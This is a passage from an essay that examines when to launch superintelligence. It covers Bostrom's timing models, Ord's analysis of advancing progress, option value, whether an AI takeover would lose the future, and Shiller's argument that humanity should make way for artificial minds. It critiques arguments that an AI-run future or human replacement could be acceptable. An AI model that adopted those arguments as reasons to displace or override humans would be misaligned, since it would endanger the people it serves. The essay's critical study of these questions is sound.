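Humanity could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed fraction each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch comes after t* years, where

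t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that probability. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- ln is the natural logarithm. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

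Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls each year by 10 percent of its value the year before. Then r is about 0.105, the expression in brackets is about 2.68, and t* is about 9.4 years. By then the risk will have fallen to about 19 percent, but about 21 percent of the people now alive will have died. A person alive today therefore has a 64 percent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

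The formula compares deaths from a launch with deaths from ordinary causes during the delay. After 9.4 years, one more year of safety work would lower the launch risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die of ordinary causes in that year, and four fifths of them, or about two percent of everyone, would have survived a launch. Waiting therefore saves more people than it loses only until then.

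The best level of risk at which to launch doesn't depend on the starting risk. If the starting risk were 80 percent, the best wait would be 13.8 years, and the launch would still come at 19 percent. Slow safety progress is a reason to launch sooner, because waiting then reduces the risk so little. If the risk fell by only 1 percent a year, the best policy would be to launch immediately at any risk up to 69 percent. Fast progress also shortens the wait, because the risk soon falls low enough to launch. For a starting risk of 50 percent that halves every year, Bostrom calculates a best wait of 3.9 years.

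In the 9.4-year case, expected remaining life is about 910 years. Launching today at even odds gives 700. Waiting thirty years gives only about 670, even though the risk would have fallen to 2 percent, because more than half of today's population would have died by then.

That last result depends on a death rate that is too high. A constant rate of 2.5 percent a year would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than half a million a day. The true figure, which Bostrom quotes, is 170,000 a day, or about 0.8 percent of the population a year. His rate gives the right average lifespan, but it puts far too many of the deaths in the next few years, which are the years that matter for timing. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, perhaps to 1 percent in the early 2040s. Using 1 percent in the formula instead of 2.5 doesn't refute the argument, but it lengthens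 the best wait to about seventeen years and lowers the risk at launch to 8 percent.

### Impatience, better lives and fear of death

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. The table gives the best waiting times when the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
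| Later years count less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting changes the waits only modestly, but it changes the result of the now-or-never model much more. At 3 percent a year, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 1.8 times as much as a life of 40, because the later centuries count for almost nothing. The tolerable risk of death therefore falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. Some philosophers think it irrational to care less about part of one's own life merely because it comes later. But a person might reasonably care less about her future self in the year 3000 if that self would remember nothing of her present life.

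Making life better after the launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point, because a person with more to gain also wants to be surer of surviving to enjoy it. Even if that life were infinitely good, someone facing a 50 percent risk of death that fell by 10 percent a year should, on these assumptions, wait about three and a half years. If the improvement is large enough, discounting the future shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, since an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

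Risk aversion matters more than the table suggests. As Bostrom points out, few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die on the spot. He therefore values each extra year a little less than the one before, so that the value of a life of x years is proportional to x raised to the power 1 − γ. He sets γ, the degree of risk aversion, at 0.26, a typical value in health economics. A person with this degree of risk aversion would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40 percent chance of dying tonight in return for a doubled life, which very few people would. If she would instead accept at most a 10 percent chance of dying for a doubled life, then on the same kind of curve, and without any discounting, she would accept at most a 42 percent risk for 1,400 years.

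Researchers estimated these values by asking about ordinary lifespans, so nobody knows whether they apply to a 1,400-year life.

### Riches instead of years

The shape of the curve matters even more if the benefit is wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, the best length of time is highly sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

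The answer can be sensitive to how much people value life relative to consumption. Suppose the AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. At first, people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year, and this ratio rises as they get richer. They should switch the AI off once the ratio reaches ten, because the expected loss from a 1 percent chance of death then equals the gain from 10 percent more consumption.

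How soon they reach that point depends on how much their well-being rises with consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years. They then face a 33 percent chance of dying and, if they survive, end up about 55 times richer. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken about a 4 percent risk of death. Both assumptions are common in economics.

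Jones also finds that the planner should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates. A billionaire has little use for a second billion but may well want another forty years of life. People who are already comfortable should not risk much to become rich, so life extension is a much better reason to develop AI quickly than economic growth is.

### A short pause near the end

Bostrom thinks safety is more likely to improve sharply once researchers have the actual system to work on than to improve at a steady rate throughout. They could run it in a restricted setting, look for ways it fails, and perhaps use it to help with the research. He therefore splits the time before launch into a first phase, when nobody can yet build a superintelligence and safety work is slow, and a second, when somebody can and only has to decide how long to delay launching it. He supposes that in the second phase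 the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then at 25 percent a year for another year, and more slowly after that.

Suppose the first phase lasts five years, the risk starts at 50 percent, and safety work in that phase and in the slower years after the burst removes 5 percent of it a year. Bostrom finds that the best pause is 1.3 years, just long enough for the burst of fast progress to end, and that the risk at launch would be about 20 percent. If the developers could skip the first phase, he would want them to skip it and launch 1.3 years from today, at a risk of about 26 percent. His strategy, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to get through the first phase quickly and then pause before launch.

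It makes sense to save a pause for when it will do the most good. But the case for rushing to reach that point depends on a burst of safety progress whose size Bostrom assumed and nobody has measured. If the burst were small, rushing through the first phase would give up years of useful research for little gain. The advice could also be wrong if a system near the threshold were already too dangerous to experiment on.

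Tests could help determine how long the pause should last. In another version of the model, developers don't know how risky their system is, and they test it each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk itself, so a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. In a scenario with five years of preparation and faster safety progress, even these poor tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from about 15 percent to 11.5 percent. Bostrom adds that the tests' value depends on whether the people in charge let bad results delay the launch.

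He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit the next one. It might drive research into military programmes or into countries that take less care. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it ended. A temporary halt might also turn into a permanent ban. He is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead for safety work, because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But Bostrom says the current lead, whoever has it, is a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore usually need an agreement between rivals, or a government to impose it, and he trusts those kinds of pause less.

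Changes in ordinary medicine could alter the timing more than any of this. If treatments for ageing arrived without a superintelligence, people would have less need to hurry to build one. Bostrom imagines everyone becoming confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years. Fewer people would then die during fifty more years of safety work than would die during ten years of waiting now. He does not estimate how likely such treatments are, which is a serious gap in a paper that models safety progress in such detail. In discussion with readers he agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing the dead for later revival, would be a good way to reduce the harm of waiting. Someone who wants a long life and has money to spend may do better to fund that work than faster AI.

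### Old people, young people and the worst off

The best time to launch differs from person to person. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Under the formula, a man whose illness kills one patient in eight every year would do best to launch today. A healthy woman of 20 has less than one chance in a thousand of dying in the next year. For her own sake, she would do best to wait until well into her forties, when the risk would be below 4 percent but the man would almost certainly be dead.

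Bostrom thinks the worse off should get more weight, which favours launching superintelligence earlier. Prioritarianism holds that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, so the sick, the old and the poor have a stronger claim than people who are already doing well. They also have less to lose from the gamble and less time to wait for better odds.

It is less obvious that the old are worse off. An 80-year-old has few years left, but she has already lived longer than many people ever do. Bostrom replies with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because he has lived less so far. That seems right, and it suggests that what matters is the total length of a life. But this does little to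 support the 80-year-old's claim. Bostrom thinks people around 80 have the shortest expected total lives in rich countries, but only because he expects medicine to keep improving for the young. She has still had a long life by any historical standard.

He also considers the idea that a life is like a cup that is full at about seventy. If so, a launch would threaten the young with the loss of a normal lifespan and offer the old little they needed, so the best date would be much later. Bostrom suspects that people find this idea attractive because old age now brings pain, loneliness and loss of ability, which a superintelligence might cure. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. Many old people surely do want to go on living, but it doesn't follow that they would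 want to at the risk of their grandchildren's lives.

Bostrom mentions those grandchildren, but he thinks people's concern for their families roughly cancels out. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandson's sake, and he might want an earlier one for hers. I doubt the two wishes are equally strong, because most grandparents would be horrified if a grandchild took a large risk of dying young to save them.

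Another weakness of the argument from priority is that it identifies the worst off by how their lives would go without a superintelligence. If the launch fails, the worst-off people in history will be the babies it kills, who will have lived only a year or two. A prioritarian who cares about how lives actually turn out should give great weight to those babies, which favours waiting. The argument also depends on the poor getting the treatments. Effective drugs for HIV arrived in 1996, but years later most patients in Africa still could not get them. A superintelligence might make medicine cheap enough to keep this from happening again, but that would also depend on who owned the superintelligence.

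### Killing 97 percent of people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models could also stand for the fraction of people a launch would be expected to kill. One reader objected with an example in which a superintelligence would certainly kill 97 percent of humanity and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years each (0.03 × 1,400), which is more than 40, so by the go/no-go arithmetic the launch would be worthwhile, although almost everyone would regard it as an atrocity.

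The reader then argued that the gamble is even worse than the massacre, because the massacre leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild, while a gamble with a 97 percent risk leaves nobody if it goes wrong. So anyone who cares at all about what comes after us should prefer the massacre, and if the massacre is monstrous, so is the gamble. The reader thought this applied to the later models too, since the launch in them often happens at a high risk.

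Bostrom replied that he meant the simple model to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model ignores how the years are shared out and whether each extra year is worth as much as the last. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to progress. Some people also object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and in the massacre a few people live for centuries while the rest die, whereas everyone in the gamble has the same fate.

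The first reply is correct, and it is a good reason not to quote the 97 percent figure as a recommendation. The second is weaker, because although a government that declines to ban a technology may be allowing progress, a company that switches on a system it believes has a 19 percent chance of killing everyone is doing something much closer to killing. It matters that the company doesn't intend the deaths, but lack of intent wouldn't excuse a man who fired a gun into a crowd to test it. The appeal to equality is also weak, because the absence of inequality after everyone has died does little to make up for their deaths.

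The reader's argument shows that an increase in the average lifespan can't justify a launch by itself, but it doesn't show that every risk is wrong. People build roads knowing that some drivers will die on them, and nobody thinks this is the same as shooting those drivers. Still, a launch needs a further reason why it is acceptable to expose these people to this danger. The surgery comparison makes this easy to miss, because a patient normally agrees to her own operation.

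### Would people really live for 1,400 years?

Everything so far assumes that a superintelligence that doesn't kill people will make them live very long lives, but it might not. Ageing might be harder to cure than it looks, the superintelligence might not try to cure it, or its owners might keep the cure for themselves. Discussing weaker AI systems, Bostrom points out that new treatments usually need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. In his models, though, death rates fall to their new level at the moment of launch.

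The simple model can take account of this doubt. Suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that surviving the launch brings 1,400 years, and otherwise people get their usual 40. The tolerable risk of extinction drops from 97 percent to 77 percent, which is still very high. If the chance is 1 percent, the tolerable risk is 25 percent. By this arithmetic, a king in 1450 who gave an alchemist one chance in a hundred of making a true elixir of life should have let him try even if the experiment had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth. (The king's subjects had shorter lives to lose, so he could have gone higher.)

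The multiplication there is correct, but the reasoning is flawed. When a prize is large enough, a tiny chance of winning it outweighs almost anything, so people who decide by simple averages can be swayed by whoever promises the most. Discounting and risk aversion reduce this problem, but they also weaken the case for hurrying. With the 3 percent discount rate, a 10 percent chance of 1,400 years justifies a risk of only about 7 percent.

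The models also leave out the possibility that people survive and wish they hadn't. Bostrom assumes that life after a launch has a positive quality in every case. But a superintelligence that could keep a person healthy for centuries could also keep her in misery for just as long, which would be worse than extinction. Vinge feared, among other outcomes, that machines would use minds like ours as parts. If a thousand years of misery are as bad as a thousand good years are good, each percentage point of risk of the misery cancels out a percentage point of chance of the good years.

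### What people want besides years

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is dismayed by the exercise. He credits Bostrom with a large influence on his thinking about AI, and at 58 he stands to gain from a cure for ageing sooner than most readers. But he thinks most people's preferences are very different from those in the models. If asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, he expects that they would find the question absurd and would not offer even 1 percent.

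That is a guess, and people often refuse unfamiliar new treatments when first asked about them, then later change their minds. Häggström accepts that somebody could call the public confused about its own interests, but he regards that as paternalism, and he has a point. A doctor may tell a patient that she is underestimating the benefits of an operation, but he may not operate without her consent, even if his calculations favour it.

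In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another reader objected that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that love of children favours a later launch, while love of parents favours an earlier one. He thought AI might help people understand the world, which most don't understand very well now. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of how to reduce existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of the future's potential.

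That last answer seems mistaken, because the people who have this wish are alive now. If a father wants there to be schools and orchestras after his death, and everyone dies in 2035, he doesn't get what he wanted. We can count that as a harm to him without caring about future people for their own sake. If well-being includes only what a person experiences, his unfulfilled wish doesn't harm him, but the person-affecting view doesn't require such a narrow account of well-being.

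It is harder to say how strongly people have this wish. A participant in the same forum discussion argued that they show little sign of it, since they save little, have fewer children than their parents did, and burn fossil fuels despite decades of warnings. He also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. But people can think extinction very bad without thinking it uniquely bad. Their behavior doesn't show indifference either, since a man who smokes may still love his children, and a couple who have one child instead of four may still care whether there are any people in 2100.

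Even a modest wish for humanity to survive can change the answer. In the earlier case, with a risk of 50 percent falling by 10 percent a year, launching in 9.4 years was best for a person's own lifespan. If she would give up a tenth of her expected years to make humanity's survival more likely, she could wait about twenty years instead. That would cut the risk at launch by about two thirds, from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

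### Is it advice?

Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". No one can simply choose when superintelligence arrives, and trying to hit the ideal date might produce a much worse outcome. In reply to readers, he added that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks it may deserve seats in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which delegates for different ethical theories bargain over what to do, and it is then useful to know how its delegates would vote.

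Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He predicts that Bostrom will make a case for speed and, when somebody objects, will say he was only working out what follows from one theory. I think this is half right. Philosophers often work out the implications of views they don't hold, and the paper's subtitle includes the words "Existing People". But a reader in a hurry will remember the surgery and the harbour, and those lines are not conditional. The paper even says it becomes "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The forum version uses a better word, "plausible".

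The surgery argument explains why a dying person may hope for a superintelligence without being wicked or foolish. It gives much less support to a company that wants to build one quickly, because the company would be risking the lives of other people, including children, who have different death rates and fears and haven't agreed to the risk. The argument also reflects only one moral view, which counts only people now alive. Bostrom argued in 2003 that once future generations count, even very long delays can be worth it if they make extinction less likely.

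## Do future lives give a reason to hurry or to wait?

A calculation that counts only people now alive leaves out almost everyone who might ever live. If humans or their descendants settle other solar systems, future people could vastly outnumber the eight billion on Earth today. On an impersonal view, their lives matter too. This seems to make hurrying even more urgent, because the sooner settlement starts, the more of these lives there will be.

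Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost with each second of delay, counting only those in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own.

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars, or ten trillion.
2. An advanced civilisation could surround each star with computers that together perform about 10⁴² operations a second.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the computers could run 10³⁸ simulated human minds at once.
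4. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay costs 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ for every second.

The last division gives 3 × 10²⁸, which Bostrom rounds up. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he also calculates the loss by supposing that ten billion biological humans could live around each star. It is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge. He assumes the lives would be worth living, because a civilisation able to settle galaxies could probably make them so. If most of the lives were miserable, the same calculation would be a reason never to settle space.

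### A percentage point for ten million years

Bostrom nevertheless concluded that a utilitarian should put safety before speed. A late start loses a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He thought that one percentage point less existential risk would be worth "a delay of over 10 million years". This follows from how long the galaxies will last. If the usable future is T years long and every year is equally valuable, then:

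- cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains, on average, 0.01 × T years of that future;
- a delay of d years loses at most d of them, so the cut is worth any delay shorter than 0.01 × T.

If T is a billion years, 0.01 × T is 10 million years. Bostrom is right to say "over" 10 million, since he measures the lifespan of galaxies in billions of years. A delay also loses nothing if humanity would have perished anyway, so a 50 percent chance of survival roughly doubles the acceptable delay.

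The number of lives per second doesn't affect the result, because it multiplies both the gain and the loss, so only the length of the future matters. A ten-year pause in AI development would use up one hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by more than one in a hundred million.

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for people now alive is 9.4 years. For someone who counts all future lives equally and ignores every other danger, it is about 170 years. By then, the engineer with the lung disease and everyone else now living would be dead. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, but that a person-affecting utilitarian must also consider how many people will die of old age in the meantime.

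The claim that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of millions of years assumes that humanity will eventually become very safe. If every century instead carried a one-in-five chance of extinction, forever, humanity could expect to last only about 450 more years, and a one-point cut in today's risk would be worth a delay of about four and a half years. Someone who thinks the distant future is as dangerous as the present therefore has much less reason to accept long delays for safety.

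Whether value keeps growing with the number of happy people matters less. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, considers the view that value has an upper limit. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, and suggests that no better world would be worth a 99.9 percent risk of extinction. If that is right, humanity could come close to the best possible future with a tiny share of the stars. Reaching the others late would lose almost no value, but extinction would still lose nearly all of it, which strengthens the case for safety.

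### When the end date moves too

Bostrom's calculation assumes that the future ends when the stars burn out. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, asks what happens if humanity's own progress determines the end date. He draws the future as a curve whose height at any moment is the value of what is happening then. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Bringing all progress forward by a year shifts the curve one year to the left.

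If something outside human control fixes the end date, such as the death of the sun, humanity skips a year at today's level and gains an extra year at the final level. The gain is roughly

(vτ − v₀) × δt

where v₀ is the value of a year now, vτ is the value of a year at the end, and δt is the number of years by which progress moves forward. But suppose humanity will end because it discovers a technology that destroys it. Faster progress then brings the discovery forward as well, and the "gain" is roughly

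−v₀ × δt

If speeding up progress also brings humanity's end forward by the same amount, it is a loss unless life now is bad on the whole. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares it to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

Suppose a year is worth 1 unit now and will be worth 100 by the end of humanity's future. Advancing progress by a year gains 99 units if the end date stays fixed, and loses 1 if the end also comes a year sooner. Neither figure grows with the length of the future, so both are small compared with the total value of a long one. If humanity could last a million years at an average of 100 units a year, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth a million units. Ord concludes that, for a million-year future, advancing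 progress by a year is about as good as improving the chance of survival by one in a million, and he thinks the second is much easier.

Superintelligence could do more than save a year if it made progress permanently faster, so that humanity achieved in every century what would otherwise have taken two. Ord calls this permanent change of pace a speed-up, and its value grows with the length of the future. But if humanity's end also comes sooner, humanity goes through the same future in less time, and the total value falls. And if somebody would have built the machine later anyway, building it now only brings the speed-up forward. Anyone who believes that the singularity is inevitable should therefore credit the people who hurry it with only the years they save.

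A superintelligence could fit either of Ord's cases. If it kills everyone soon after launch, the end date moves with progress. If it goes well, the end date may depend on the stars instead. Suppose the odds are even and a year's delay does nothing to improve them. The delay gains humanity one more year, worth 1 unit, if the launch would have been fatal, and loses 99 units if it would have gone well. The average loss is 49 units, so waiting for its own sake is a mistake. But in the million-year future, a delay that reduced the risk by one in two million would make up for that loss.

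Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure of its direction. So in practice, someone who cares about the long future should ask whether a delay makes survival more or less likely, and can ignore the lost years. The same reasoning would favour racing ahead if that were the safest course.

Ord also points out that some kinds of progress can be advanced without others. He says he isn't arguing against progress, but if advancing all of it were bad and advancing some parts were good, advancing only the remaining parts would be even worse than advancing everything. He suggests that it might be good to speed up moral and institutional progress and to delay some technological progress.

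### Keeping the choice open

Waiting can also be valuable because people may learn something. If humans are still in charge in 2126, they can build a superintelligence then, or even hand the world over to it. If they hand the world over in 2030 and regret it, they may be unable to take it back, and if they die out, nobody will be left to reconsider. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) makes this option-value argument. It should appeal even to a successionist who is only fairly sure that machines ought to inherit the future, since waiting a century would lose so little of that future.

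Some philosophers hope for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, safe from immediate disaster, works out what is worth doing before it does anything irreversible. If the European powers of 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery would probably still be legal. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes some modest steps toward a long reflection, such as international agreements that slow AI development, treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space.

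Economists give similar advice about investments that are hard to undo. An oil company that doesn't know where prices are heading may do better to wait before it drills. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) observes that this theory predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are speeding up their AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race in which each side fears that the other will move first. The oil company, too, may lose by waiting if a neighbour can drain the same field.

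Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentions a simple model of this trade-off, in which the risk of extinction from other causes replaces the individual death rate used in the models for people now alive. The best time to launch is when the proportional increase in the chance of success from another year of safety work no longer exceeds the chance of extinction during that year. In the case where the best wait was 170 years, a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year shortens it to about 38 years, with a launch risk of just under 1 percent. At a background risk of 1 percent a year, the best wait is about 17 years, with a launch risk of nearly 9 percent.

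Enforcing a delay could do lasting damage too. Bostrom warns that it might need a strong control apparatus, which could push the world towards totalitarianism. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example of how such control could do more harm than good even if it worked. A world government would remove a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but its authoritarian rule would make every later year 5 percent worse. If the future is worth 100 with no such government and no attack, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99, while accepting it gives 95. Someone who only minimised existential risk would still accept it. A pause that never ended could itself be an existential catastrophe if it kept humanity from most of what it could have achieved.

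The people who decide later might also decide worse. A German in 1928 who left a permanent decision to the government of 1938 would have made a terrible mistake. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think the option value of avoiding extinction is small for this reason. They expect indifferent or malicious agents to control most of the bad futures, and such agents would not use the option well. A humanity wise and united enough to stop a future that was going wrong would be unlikely to have created one. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* concludes that some effort should go into improving the future if humanity survives, not that anyone should make extinction more likely.

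This is a good objection to the idea that survival guarantees a chance to correct mistakes, but a weaker reason to launch a superintelligence early. The decision now would rest mostly with a few companies and two governments that are afraid of losing to each other. It isn't hard to imagine a better group, but waiting only helps if such a group is likely to end up in charge.

### Would an AI takeover lose the future?

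A superintelligence that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxies itself, but all these comparisons treat an AI takeover like an asteroid strike that left the galaxies empty. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and doesn't mention humans. A superintelligence built on Earth would fit that description if it counts as life, and Bostrom's larger estimate already counts only minds running on computers.

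An AI takeover counts as the loss of the future only if what the AI goes on to do has little value, whether or not humans survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines an AI that takes control, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans much as humans keep giant pandas. It classes this as an existential catastrophe even though the species survives. By the same standard, it would not be an existential catastrophe if the AI filled the galaxies with wonderful lives after the last human had died.

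Suppose an AI-run future would be worth *a* times as much as a human-directed one. Cutting the risk of a takeover by one percentage point is then worth a delay of about 0.01 × (1 − *a*) × *T* years, where *T* is the length of the future in years. For a billion-year future, this is 10 million years if the AI would create nothing of value and 1 million if it would do 90 percent as well as humans. The justified delay is very long even in the second case, which isn't an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. If *a* is 1, lowering the risk justifies no delay, and if *a* is more than 1, preventing the takeover makes the future worse.

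Larry Page reportedly expected that free digital minds would almost certainly produce a good future, so he could accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic and still want to hurry. The same is true of anyone who thinks that machines would do at least as well as humans. But on the more cautious estimate of ten trillion lives a second, starting to settle the galaxies a thousandth of a second sooner would add more lives than there are people on Earth. If only the total number of good lives mattered, and machines would create as many as humans, killing everyone would be justified if it brought settlement forward by that thousandth of a second.

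## Should humanity make way for beings with better lives?

Machines could take humanity's place without killing anybody. If people stopped having children and built happy artificial minds instead, the planet would eventually belong to beings with better lives. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that this would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He thinks there is something selfish in fearing such a future. His argument has four premises.

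1. Humans will be able to create artificial minds that share every morally relevant trait of natural ones.
2. It will be fairly easy to make these minds without the defects that spoil human lives.
3. The land, energy, materials and effort that keep humans alive could support better artificial lives.
4. We should make future generations much better off whenever this would cost us comparatively little, even if our choice changes who will exist.
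5. So once such minds are possible, we should bring about the end of the human species and devote its resources to them.

The traits Shiller has in mind include consciousness, joy, love, creativity, and free will in whatever sense humans have it. He mostly assumes that machines could be conscious. His brief argument for this is that engineers are getting better at copying the functions of neurons, and a machine with enough of these copies in the right arrangement would act as we do, so it would be hard to deny that it felt as we do.

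The defects Shiller would leave out come from evolution, which favoured survival over happiness. People ache, age and die. They want things they can't have, give in to temptations they later regret, and treat outsiders cruelly. He sees no reason why every intelligent being must be like this.

Designers who could make happy minds might not do so. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists about computers capable of subjective experience. The typical respondent expected the overall welfare of these minds to be slightly positive ten years after the first one appeared, but a fifth expected it to be negative. Some feared that companies would design the minds to be useful and obedient, give them tedious work and put them through painful training. The sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously, so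 it is a poor guide to what scientists generally think. These fears make it less likely that anyone will be able to act on Shiller's conclusion, but they don't refute it, because it applies only to minds whose lives really would be much better than ours.

### People who would not otherwise exist

Any defence of the fourth premise has to address the non-identity problem. Suppose a government burns cheap coal instead of building wind farms. Over the next 150 years this changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, until hardly anyone alive would have existed if the government had built the wind farms. Their lives are hard but worth living. The policy seems to have harmed none of them, because without it they would never have been born, yet most people think it was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the puzzle partly to the intuition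 that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person.

Shiller starts from the widely shared belief that the coal policy is wrong, without trying to explain why. He states this as the principle that we should not improve our own lives at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice affects which people will exist. He then argues that anyone who accepts this duty not to harm the future should also accept a duty to benefit it.

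These duties are usually very different. A man may keep £100 that he could have given to his neighbour, but he may not steal £100 from her. She already has some money, so making her poorer is clearly different from failing to make her richer. People whose existence depends on our choice have no such starting point. The coal policy leads to one group of people and the wind policy to a different, happier group, so nobody moves from one level of well-being to the other. Shiller concludes that if it is wrong to choose the less happy group in this case, we should also choose the happier group when it is artificial.

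He adds that almost every large policy will help some people in the distant future and hurt others. If only the harms counted, hardly any policy would be permissible, so the benefits must count too.

Neither argument quite establishes his fourth premise. Lighting a million homes can justify building a dam that might drown somebody in 2150, even if nobody owed those households a dam. The coal policy may be wrong because it leaves people short of food and water, whoever they turn out to be. That explanation doesn't imply that it is wrong to bring a healthy human child into an ordinary human life just because a machine could have been happier. Its drawback is that it gives us no reason to object when a policy makes the future merely decent instead of splendid, though many people could probably accept that.

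Shiller also draws on procreative beneficence, the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. On this view, a couple with ten embryos from fertility treatment should pass over one with a gene for a painful disease. Doing so doesn't benefit the rejected embryo, but it brings about a better life than they would otherwise create. Shiller thinks the same reasoning favours an artificial child if it would have a better life than any biological one. He doesn't think being made of silicon makes a moral difference.

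Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, objects that Savulescu confuses having some reason to want the best for one's children with having an obligation to produce the best child possible. This objection applies less to Shiller, who deliberately leaves open whether replacement would be a duty. His step from one couple to a whole species is harder to defend. Savulescu's couple will have a child anyway and are choosing among their own possible children. Savulescu's principle doesn't require them to stay childless so that a healthier, more cheerful couple can have a bigger family. Shiller's argument about resources seems to favour that, provided the second couple's children would be happy enough to make up for the first couple's disappointment. He could reply that human families differ too little for this to matter, while artificial lives would be vastly better,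 but then his only objection to the first couple's giving way would be that the difference is too small.

### A gentle extinction

Shiller rules out suicide and forcing replacement on people who don't want it. Humans would either let an artificial generation follow them or dwindle over many generations. If each generation were half the size of the last, eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to disappear. He sees no reason for the last humans to feel lonely or despairing, because they would have each other and their artificial descendants for company. Anyone who wanted a biological child could still have one.

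That last permission may defeat the plan. Suppose 99 percent of people gave up having children, but the other one percent, some 80 million, refused and had four children per couple. Their descendants would number more than ten billion within seven generations. Humanity would still exist, descended entirely from people whom Shiller had not convinced. Completely voluntary replacement is therefore unlikely to be reliable unless nearly everyone comes to want it.

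The claim that replacement would do us little harm is also doubtful. Some people are happy without children, but others want a child so badly that they go through years of fertility treatment, with its injections, miscarriages and debts. An android might comfort them, but Shiller gives no evidence that it would. His principle requires only that the harm be small compared with the benefit, which he thinks could be a utopia that lasts forever. Even a miserable last century for humanity would be small by that comparison, so his principle allows much more suffering than his description of a comfortable farewell suggests.

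### Imperfection, medicine and pandas

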